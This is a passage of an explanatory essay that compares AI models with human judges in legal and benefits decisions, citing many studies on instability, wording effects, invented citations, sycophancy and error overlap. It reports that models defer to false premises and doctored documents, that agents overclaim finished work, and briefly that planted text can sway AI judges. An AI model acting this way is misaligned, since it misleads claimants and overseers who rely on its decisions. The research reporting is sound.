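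Some cases may not have one right answer, though. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* notes that asylum is a discretionary form of relief, and individual judges have considerable authority over it. That could justify some variation, but it is hard to see what purpose an 83-point gap would serve.

The gaps have not closed since 2007. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), individual judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City. These figures are cruder than the Miami ones because they compare only the two most extreme judges in each court, combine all nationalities, and cover years in which the national grant rate fell steeply.

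The same judges' denial rates can change a lot within a few years. Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). A few years earlier they had granted more than half. The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench, but 130 judges decided cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 fiscal years, and three quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points. TRAC adds that a judge's docket and current immigration policy also affect these rates, so the judges may not have changed their minds about similar people. The gaps between judges will shrink if they deny nearly everyone, but that won't make their decisions more accurate.

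Disability hearings, which George Eldridge could have had after his benefits stopped, vary as well. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that the chance of winning a typical claim could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. When *Refugee Roulette* appeared, Taylor compared asylum and disability claims in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* and described an "unhappy history" of attempts to reform how disability claims are decided.

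For its *Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), the Federal Judicial Center asked 50 federal judges to sentence offenders based on identical files. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress later created sentencing guidelines to narrow such differences. More recently, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared LLMs from three companies with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence because there was no independent way to determine the right one.

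One fairly direct test of Rane's claim is to measure whether an AI model's answers are further from the average human answer than a typical person's are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, did this with data from the researcher Jonathan Choi. The typical respondent missed the human average by 21 to 23 percentage points, and both models missed it by about as much, GPT-4.1 by 19.7 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. A model that is typically no further off than a person could still give an occasional absurd answer, which is the kind of mistake that worries Rane.

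### Checking judges' answers

Pretrial release is one of the few areas where events can show that a judge was wrong, because we can see whether released defendants return to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research, including the study behind the claim that algorithms could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42%. In that study, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without their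 day-to-day inconsistency.

Algorithms do not always do better than judges in these comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study in which a widely used pretrial risk score misclassified more defendants than judges working alone, and another in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. All such studies have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Not every difference between judges is a mistake. A strict judge may accept jailing more harmless people to release fewer dangerous ones, and a lenient judge may prefer the opposite.

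Judges also do not always decide the way they say they do. Federal courts list up to 13 factors for deciding whether consumers will confuse two trademarks, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that the courts use only two. In experiments, judges have shown many of the same biases as other people, such as giving too much weight to the first number they hear.

The best-known finding of this kind is disputed. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported on 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges ruled for prisoners about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break, and they were more likely to lose anyway. Danziger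 and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Hunger or tiredness may well make judges harsher, but without random ordering the study cannot show by how much. *Generative Gap Filling* cites both sides, along with a study finding that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after an unexpected loss by the state university's football team.

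### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

An experiment can avoid the ordering problem by giving every judge the same case and changing one detail at a time. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, used LLMs to repeat two such experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges.

The first, in Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, is an appeal adapted from the real prosecution of a Yugoslav army chief. The defendant had supplied an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes only if he had specifically directed his help toward them. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the experiment, varied two things:

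- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
- **Precedent.** The file contained either an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction, or one that it was necessary, which favored reversing it.

The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully disagree with it. It was still relevant to the legal question, whereas the designers meant the defendant's character to be irrelevant.

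Thirty-one federal judges took part. An unsympathetic defendant made them an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction, while the precedent had no significant effect. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. It was about 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when precedent favored reversal, and the defendant's sympathy made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent was against him. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Spamann and Klöhn had earlier tested 91 law students, who behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

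None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them, about 10%, also made the plainer mistake of choosing to reverse the conviction but giving reasons for upholding it. GPT-4o never did this. However, the judges had only an hour, and there were so few of them that three mistakes make a large percentage.

GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed subtle cues about sympathy. But they also say those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

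They also tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, as judges often do, it still treated the two defendants alike. When they told it to act as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it reached the same result but gave policy reasons for it. Most of the other models also behaved more like the students, although some did respond to sympathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

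### Which state's law applies to a car accident

The second experiment, by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, uses a case that is much more routine for an American judge than a war-crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

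Klerman and Spamann wrote eight versions of an accident case and fixed the correct answer to each in advance. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people involved lived in the other state at the time. Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which follows a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. The others were set in South Dakota, which follows a looser standard that the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case applies. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived, so the two approaches gave opposite answers. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic. Sixty-one federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide one version.

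In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same documents 25 times for each version. They then tested seven other models, five of which scored between 75% and 100%. The table shows some of the results.

| Decision-maker | Correct under Wyoming's rule | Correct under South Dakota's standard | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 52% |
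| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% overall, about the same as the judges, but its errors were all in one court. It was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own law said. The judges made errors in both courts. Overall accuracy alone would make GPT-4.1 and the judges look equally reliable, but a Wyoming litigant would have had no chance of a correct ruling from GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%, but without this split between the courts.

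The perfect scores are impressive, but they cover eight versions of one case. The 200 runs of GPT-5 show that it answers this case consistently, but they don't show that it would get other cases right. To check whether it might have seen the original study in training, Posner and Saran asked it to name the source of the materials. It could not, and several times it credited another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both of the models that scored 100%, and nobody appears to have published either experiment with their successors. Even repeating this test could not show whether the newer models are better, because their predecessors already got every answer right.

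### Mistakes or discretion

University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post column about the war-crimes experiment. The column said the result shows either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or "their superior wisdom," and added that the two are perhaps the same.

The case that the judges' "errors" reflect wisdom is strongest in South Dakota, where Posner and Saran doubt that the legal standard has only one right answer. Judges applying it must consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived, and the materials allowed departures from the law of the shared home state for several reasons. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the hospital treatment and the rental car were all there, which looks like an ordinary legal judgment. Since 26 of the judges' 29 "errors" came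 in South Dakota, their true error rate could be far below 48%.

The judges may also have disliked the damages cap. Only 31% of them applied it, whereas 46% would have if every judge had given the correct answer. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the results in Wyoming, where two of the three judges who gave the wrong answer used a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Many state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so other judges have thought them unfair too.

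Their written reasons suggest, however, that many of the others made a mistake rather than exercised discretion. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota errors, the judge wrote that the parties lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, because the driver had moved, but the relevant fact is where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

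Judicial discretion is harder to defend in the war-crimes experiment, because it means letting a defendant's likability affect whether he is found guilty. Posner and Saran accept that remorse might arguably be evidence of his state of mind during the crimes, though none of the judges gave this as a reason. They think the students' results count against the AI, because if following precedent makes GPT-4o the better judge, it must also make law students better judges than experienced professionals, which they find implausible. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

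This argument proves less than it seems to, because students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality. Due process also gives a reason to distrust such discretion. The reasons that *Goldberg* requires are supposed to be the real ones, and a defendant cannot answer a judge's dislike if the judge never mentions it. A judge who openly refuses to apply an unfair cap at least gives the losing side a stated reason to challenge on appeal.

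The bail research raises the same problem. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but they also considered how serious the crime was. An algorithm that follows the statute will therefore seem more accurate than the judges. Posner and Saran suggest that this partial defiance may be a normal and even healthy part of the legal system, because it lets judges avoid absurd or unpopular results. Such defiance is easier to accept when a judge spares someone from a harsh rule than when a judge jails someone the statute would release.

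LLMs seem unable to balance law against justice, as discretion requires. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Their answers also varied much less than people's.

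If a more consistent machine replaced judges, somebody would still exercise discretion by choosing the machine. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports how five AI systems answered when asked whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. That gap is wider than the one between the most and least generous asylum judges in San Francisco. If an agency used one model for every case, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but the agency's choice of model would also settle a contested legal question for everyone.

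### What the law tolerates

American courts tolerate considerable variation in human decisions. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, challenged his sentence using a study of the state's murder cases. The study found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him because he had not proved that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court called apparent disparities in sentencing "an inevitable part of our criminal justice system."

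*McCleskey* concerned equal protection and cruel and unusual punishment, not due process. But the presumption of honesty and integrity in *Withrow* makes unconscious bias similarly hard to prove, because a judge who is unaware of a bias is unlikely to leave much evidence of it.

Courts are far less tolerant of corruption. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), a man had been convicted of murder before a Chicago judge who had taken bribes from other defendants. The man, who had not paid a bribe, argued that the judge had been harsher on defendants like him to avoid looking soft. The Supreme Court allowed him to seek evidence of this. Unlike McCleskey, he had a known reason to doubt his own judge's honesty.

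Judges also may not decide cases by chance, even when they are honest. In the April 2026 lecture, Posner said of very close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin," so that people can argue about the result. But in 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed James Michael Shull, a family-court judge, for literally tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas, and for other misconduct in his courtroom.

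Deciding a custody dispute by a fair coin flip favors neither parent, and in a close case it may be right about as often as a judge, but the result doesn't depend on what the parents say. The federal judges in the car-accident experiment reached the answers designed to be correct only slightly more often than a coin flip would, but they had read the arguments and gave reasons that a higher court could check. It is harder to tell whether an LLM that changes its answer when asked the same question again is more like the judges or the coin, because it also gives reasons, but those reasons may be a product of chance.

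## How AI errors differ from human errors in a single case

An LLM that changes its answer when someone repeats the question is deciding partly by chance, as James Shull did when he tossed a coin and lost his job as a judge. Researchers call this instability. Critics also complain that AI decision-makers react to wording that should not matter, invent facts and authorities, defer to false premises, and fail on unusual cases. People make similar errors of all five kinds, so the comparison depends on how similar the errors are and whether newer models still make them.

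### Different answers to the same question

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They had an LLM condense each case into five paragraphs, three with the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. The LLM also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the training data of the models being tested. They then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question, with identical text and settings that minimized randomness. A model counted as unstable on a question if at least one of its 20 answers differed from the others.

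| Model (all now superseded) | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

For both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, often only a few of the 20 answers to a question differed from the rest, so the figure for Gemini 1.5 does not mean that it answered half of the questions at random. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument. One free-speech case, for example, depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers varied on that point. Either answer may be defensible when judges themselves disagree, but a person who loses such a case receives a respectable opinion with no indication that another run might have produced the opposite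 result.

An LLM writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, or part of a word, and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the LLM always picks the most probable option, so the same question should produce the same answer.

An AI model often gives different answers to the same input because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

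A server processes many users' questions together in batches, and its software groups the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift the word probabilities very slightly. This usually has no effect, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Engineers had often blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines ran the same large calculation 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, which suggests that the batches are the cause instead.

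The post also explains how to write software whose results don't depend on the size of the batch, so an agency could insist on repeatable answers. Everyone who submitted the same words would then get the same answer. But the answers would be no less arbitrary, because rounding could still decide a case when the two outcomes are nearly tied.

Newer models are mostly more consistent, although they were tested on easier or different material. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in Posner and Saran's car-accident case, but that case had a fixed answer. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models from 2025 and 2026 choose the better of two AI-written answers, ten times per pair at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of questions, compared with about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes came mainly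 in close calls. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted leaving their work incomplete, and it gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1% of 774 items.

Since September 2026, companies have also offered decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five such models. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. Rounding still had an effect, since one model, Jev, returned exactly the same probabilities for only 36% of the questions. But because a decision model writes no text, a small difference cannot grow from one word to the next.

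A company can also change a model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 89.7% of questions about one complicated legal rule in March and 98.5% in April. Two people with identical claims could have received different decisions because one applied a month earlier.

Human judges are also inconsistent, and may well be more so. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most of the judges it studied decided similar cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time. Some of those differences were probably justified, since the cases were not identical. But people do not always give the same answers to identical questions either. In Studdiford and Lupyan's retest, the correlation between people's first and second results was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Human judges had also split on all 500 of the appeals, so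 a different panel might have reached the opposite outcome in many of them.

Instability is easier to detect in a machine. Before an LLM decides any real claims, an agency can give it the same case 20 times and check whether its decisions differ. This test wouldn't work on a judge, who would remember the case.

### Wording that should not matter

When a contractor and an insurer disagreed over whether a policy covered the contractor's work, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked LLMs what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He reasoned that models trained on so much everyday English should reflect how people use a word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* by giving 15 models 138 insurance disputes and phrasing the final question in nine ways. One version asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no", and another offered "no or yes".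 Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered.

Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download, all now old. The models' answers varied with the phrasing of the question, sometimes drastically. The researchers warn that a party to a case could exploit this by choosing the phrasing that favors it. The answers also matched the judgments of 1,338 people only moderately at best, and only for some phrasings.

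An LLM receives the facts of a case and their framing as a single text. Every word in that text affects the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, including words that a lawyer would ignore. Training can weaken the effect of an irrelevant word, but no rule in the model excludes it.

The order in which an LLM reads the two sides is a good test because it should have no legal weight. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of the parties and their arguments affected the decisions of every model tested. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found almost no such effect when five LLMs from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose the better of two answers. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and the material were different. Legal disputes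 may also be more evenly balanced than a choice between a good answer and a worse one.

Decision models did much worse in the same tests. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues examined changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. So the systems that most reliably give the same answer when a case is rerun are also more easily swayed by presentation, and an agency that tested only for instability would choose the wrong product. Even well-calibrated decision models, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right, were swayed.

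AI models are much less erratic when a case depends on a clear rule. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to immigration cases that depended on a plain threshold, such as whether someone had applied for asylum within 365 days. Over more than 9,000 decisions, the stories changed the outcome by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and they had no effect on six of the eight models. The asylum deadline cases had the most distressing stories and also showed no effect. Whether this consistency is welcome depends on the rule.

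People also make this kind of error. A sympathetic defendant swayed the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment, and changing one word in Studdiford and Lupyan's stove problem misled both people and models.

### Invented facts and confident guesses

An LLM learns to produce likely text, and a made-up citation can look just as likely as a real one, with two plausible party names, a court and a year. Many of the tests developers use make this worse by giving a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

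*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested what LLMs do when the correct legal authority is missing. In a multiple-choice test, the models had to identify the holding, or legal ruling, that a court was citing. Most models cited some authority even when the correct one was missing. In one example, the researchers replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and all six LLMs in the study chose the replacement.

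The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals to answer, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The first figure below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

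| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. One that knows only 40% and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest is wrong 6% of the time, although its hallucination rate is much lower. Still, a gap between 4% and 59% among models released within a few months of each other suggests that guessing depends largely on how a company builds its model and is not unavoidable in LLMs.

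Specialized legal AI products still hallucinate. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) cite an evaluation, co-written by one of them, that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal-research tools. In August 2026 they asked one such tool to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania, it analyzed a law about municipal pensions instead. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes, but its answers were substantially more complete and accurate than the tool's for at least seven of the states. A database now lists more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss real or suspected AI fabrications, a few of which appeared in judges' own orders.

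In benefits claims, missing facts may be a more common danger than fake citations. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) warns that LLMs sound equally confident whether or not the evidence supports a conclusion. Most tests of LLMs on legal questions supply every relevant fact, so they can't show whether a model would notice that one was missing. The agency that reviewed George Eldridge's benefits sought medical reports before deciding, but an LLM given only his questionnaire might have decided without them.

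Officials also guess and get facts wrong. In the car-accident experiment, for example, some judges were wrong about where the parties lived. Experts' answers also vary widely in quality. Ho and Martin describe a blind study in which contract-law professors rated as harmful 3.5% of AI answers to common hypothetical cases, but nearly 40% of one colleague's answers.

People rarely invent a complete court case by accident. A lawyer who invents one without using AI is almost certainly lying, and the profession has rules and punishments for that. An honest person who half remembers a case usually knows that the memory is vague and looks it up. An LLM may cite an invented case with no sign of doubt, so the reader has to check citations that would be safe to trust in an honest colleague's draft.

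One clear advantage of models is that they rarely lose information they have been given. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, people could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat at least 20 when it wasn't told to imitate a person. The models also scored almost perfectly on questions about stories, articles and maps. An LLM is less likely than a tired official to overlook a date on page 40 of a medical file, but it may add something that isn't in the file.

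### Deference to false premises

Judges sometimes ask a lawyer a misleading question to see whether the lawyer will object. Ho and Martin had a model answer the questions from the appeals court hearing on the law that threatened to ban TikTok. Its answers were impressive, and one included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after several follow-up questions. But when a question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it.

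Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy. One cause is training on human approval, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The same training teaches a model to rely on the documents it receives, which is usually good, since a decision-maker is supposed to work from the case file.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) measured how badly altered legal texts can mislead AI models. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. Each model answered them without documents, then with the correct legal texts, and then with altered texts that pointed toward a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

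| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best use of correct documents but was among the worst when the documents were misleading. Misleading documents led it to get many questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without them. Molfetta and colleagues argue that larger models defer more to the documents and that the problem is worst in law. The claim about law is doubtful for Gemini, whose score on medical questions also fell, from 86.9% to 18.8%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

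The study did not test people, and a lawyer who had only a doctored copy of a statute would probably be misled too. But lawyers usually have another copy and an opponent who will point out the discrepancy. The results are therefore most worrying for a benefits office, where often nobody argues the other side.

Records of earlier decisions can also sway AI decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), seven models decided whether to approve requests under a written policy, with access to similar past cases. In close cases, four of them leaned toward the recorded outcomes. One model, DeepSeek, repeated wrong outcomes from the records, and neither of the two instructions the researchers tried removed the effect of the recorded outcomes on it. Lukassen and colleagues also found that text planted in the material under review can sway some AI judges. Someone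 could plant such text in a legal filing.

People can also defer too little, as the federal judges may have done with the precedent in the war-crimes experiment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* suggests that a decision-maker, whether a person or a model, must be open to persuasion, or the hearing is pointless, but must also be able to reach and defend its own view. The smaller models tested were hard to persuade, apparently because they had trouble comparing the arguments. The larger ones seemed to resist for the better reason that they had formed a view of the question.

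### Cases unlike the training data

An LLM learns most about what appears most often in its training data. If a case looks ordinary but differs in one decisive respect, the LLM may still give the usual answer. This matters for due process, since people often need a hearing because their case is unusual.

Some cases fall under an earlier version of a statute, for instance because the events took place before the law changed. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine models on such cases and on cases under the new law. All nine scored above 70% on the new law and below 25% on the old. Every version of the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models it tested also did worse on the old law. Extra computation did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 40.6% on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 32.9% at its highest.

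Exceptions to exceptions cause similar trouble. The complicated rule on which Claude Opus 4.6 improved between March and April had three levels of exceptions. In another case from *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 confused two separate exemptions and found an eligible person ineligible in all three runs, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake. GPT-5.4 was right every time. These results go out of date quickly, however. When the researchers repeated their tests six weeks later, several earlier figures no longer held, and they withdrew one finding.

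People also miss exceptions to rules. In Kimber Taylor's case, staff at Florida's call center overlooked the protection for new mothers, which they should have known about. It is still uncertain whether people and models miss the same exceptions.

### Whether people and models err on the same cases

Two decision-makers can be equally accurate and still fail different people. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide:

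$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong about the same case. A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same cases, and a kappa of 0 means their errors coincide no more often than by chance.

Suppose an official and an AI system are each right in 80% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree in 68% of cases by chance. If they actually agree in 74% of cases, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

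If the AI gets 20 of 100 cases wrong and kappa is 0.19, the official would get 13 of those 20 right. The official would get 16 right if kappa were 0, and none if it were 1. The lower the kappa, the more errors an independent second decision can catch, as in the skin-cancer example.

Kappa can be calculated from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, although they did not do so. Taking the court's decision as correct, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were each right slightly more than half of the time, so they would agree on about 50% of answers by chance. They agreed on 79%, which gives a kappa of about 0.58. The other two pairs of models have kappas of 0.44 and 0.40. Some of this agreement may come from the LLM-written summaries that all three models read, because a slanted summary would push them toward the same answer. There seems to be no equivalent figure for an AI system and human officials deciding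 the same legal claims. The closest evidence comes from LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles, where people and models mostly struggled with different puzzles.

Kappa measures which cases go wrong, but not what the wrong answers are. This makes no difference for a yes-or-no decision, which has only one wrong answer. For more complicated decisions, the content of the error also matters, and several studies have found that models make mistakes very similar to those people make.

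*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested language models on 3,202 school-type questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When a model got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it had picked among the wrong answers at random. The models were small or old, and the probabilities they gave to the wrong answers matched the students' choices only moderately.

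LeGris and colleagues found a similar resemblance in 2026. The most common mistake for both people and models was to apply the right operation with the wrong detail, such as always coloring the top-right shape red when the rule was to color the odd one out. This mistake accounted for 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct and more than 60% of those made by the two strongest model setups. There were smaller differences, with models more likely to add unnecessary arithmetic and people more likely to skip a step.

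It is unclear whether models become more or less like people as they improve. In the grid puzzles, the better models' mistakes were harder to tell apart from human ones. But in Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, the model that matched people best, Gemma 4 12B, was right only 61% of the time. Both findings could be true, because the first is about the form of the mistakes and the second about which problems cause them.

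In legal judgment, models also disagree less than people do when the rules don't cover a case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. On ten of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading LLMs did. The other five answered a question for which the official grading rules didn't cover essays that reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

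Most of the LLMs graded like the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one. The study is very small, but it shows how a model can seem reliable because it always gives the majority's answer. A student might welcome that, but someone whose claim depends on a minority view of the law would have a chance with some human judges and perhaps none with an LLM.

### Differences of kind and of degree

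| AI failing | Nearest human failing | Kind or degree | In recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Deciding similar cases differently | Degree | Shrinking, but not retested on hard legal questions |
| Sensitivity to wording | Reacting to sympathy or to how someone puts a question | Degree | Shrinking for the order of answers in LLMs, severe in decision models |
| Inventing authorities | Misremembering or bluffing | Kind | Depends heavily on the model |
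| Deference to false premises | Trusting an official-looking document | Probably degree | Still present, but not measured in the latest models |
| Failure on unusual cases | Missing an exception | Degree | Persists, with some improvement |

Inventing cases is a distinct kind of error because the usual explanations for human error do not fit it. An honest official may misread or forget a case, but will very rarely remember a detailed one that never existed. Sensitivity to wording is harder to classify. Judges respond to sympathy, but sympathy at least relates to the person before them. A judge is unlikely to change a ruling because a question ended in "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Sensitivity to such trivial changes looks like a difference in kind, although people's survey answers can shift for reasons almost as trivial.

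Rane's phrase "far outside the expected distribution" fits some AI errors, such as inventing a case or changing an answer when two words switch order. It does not fit inconsistent decisions on close legal questions, which human judges also make, or missed exceptions, which look ordinary but can do the most harm in a benefits program.

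## One system's error in thousands of cases

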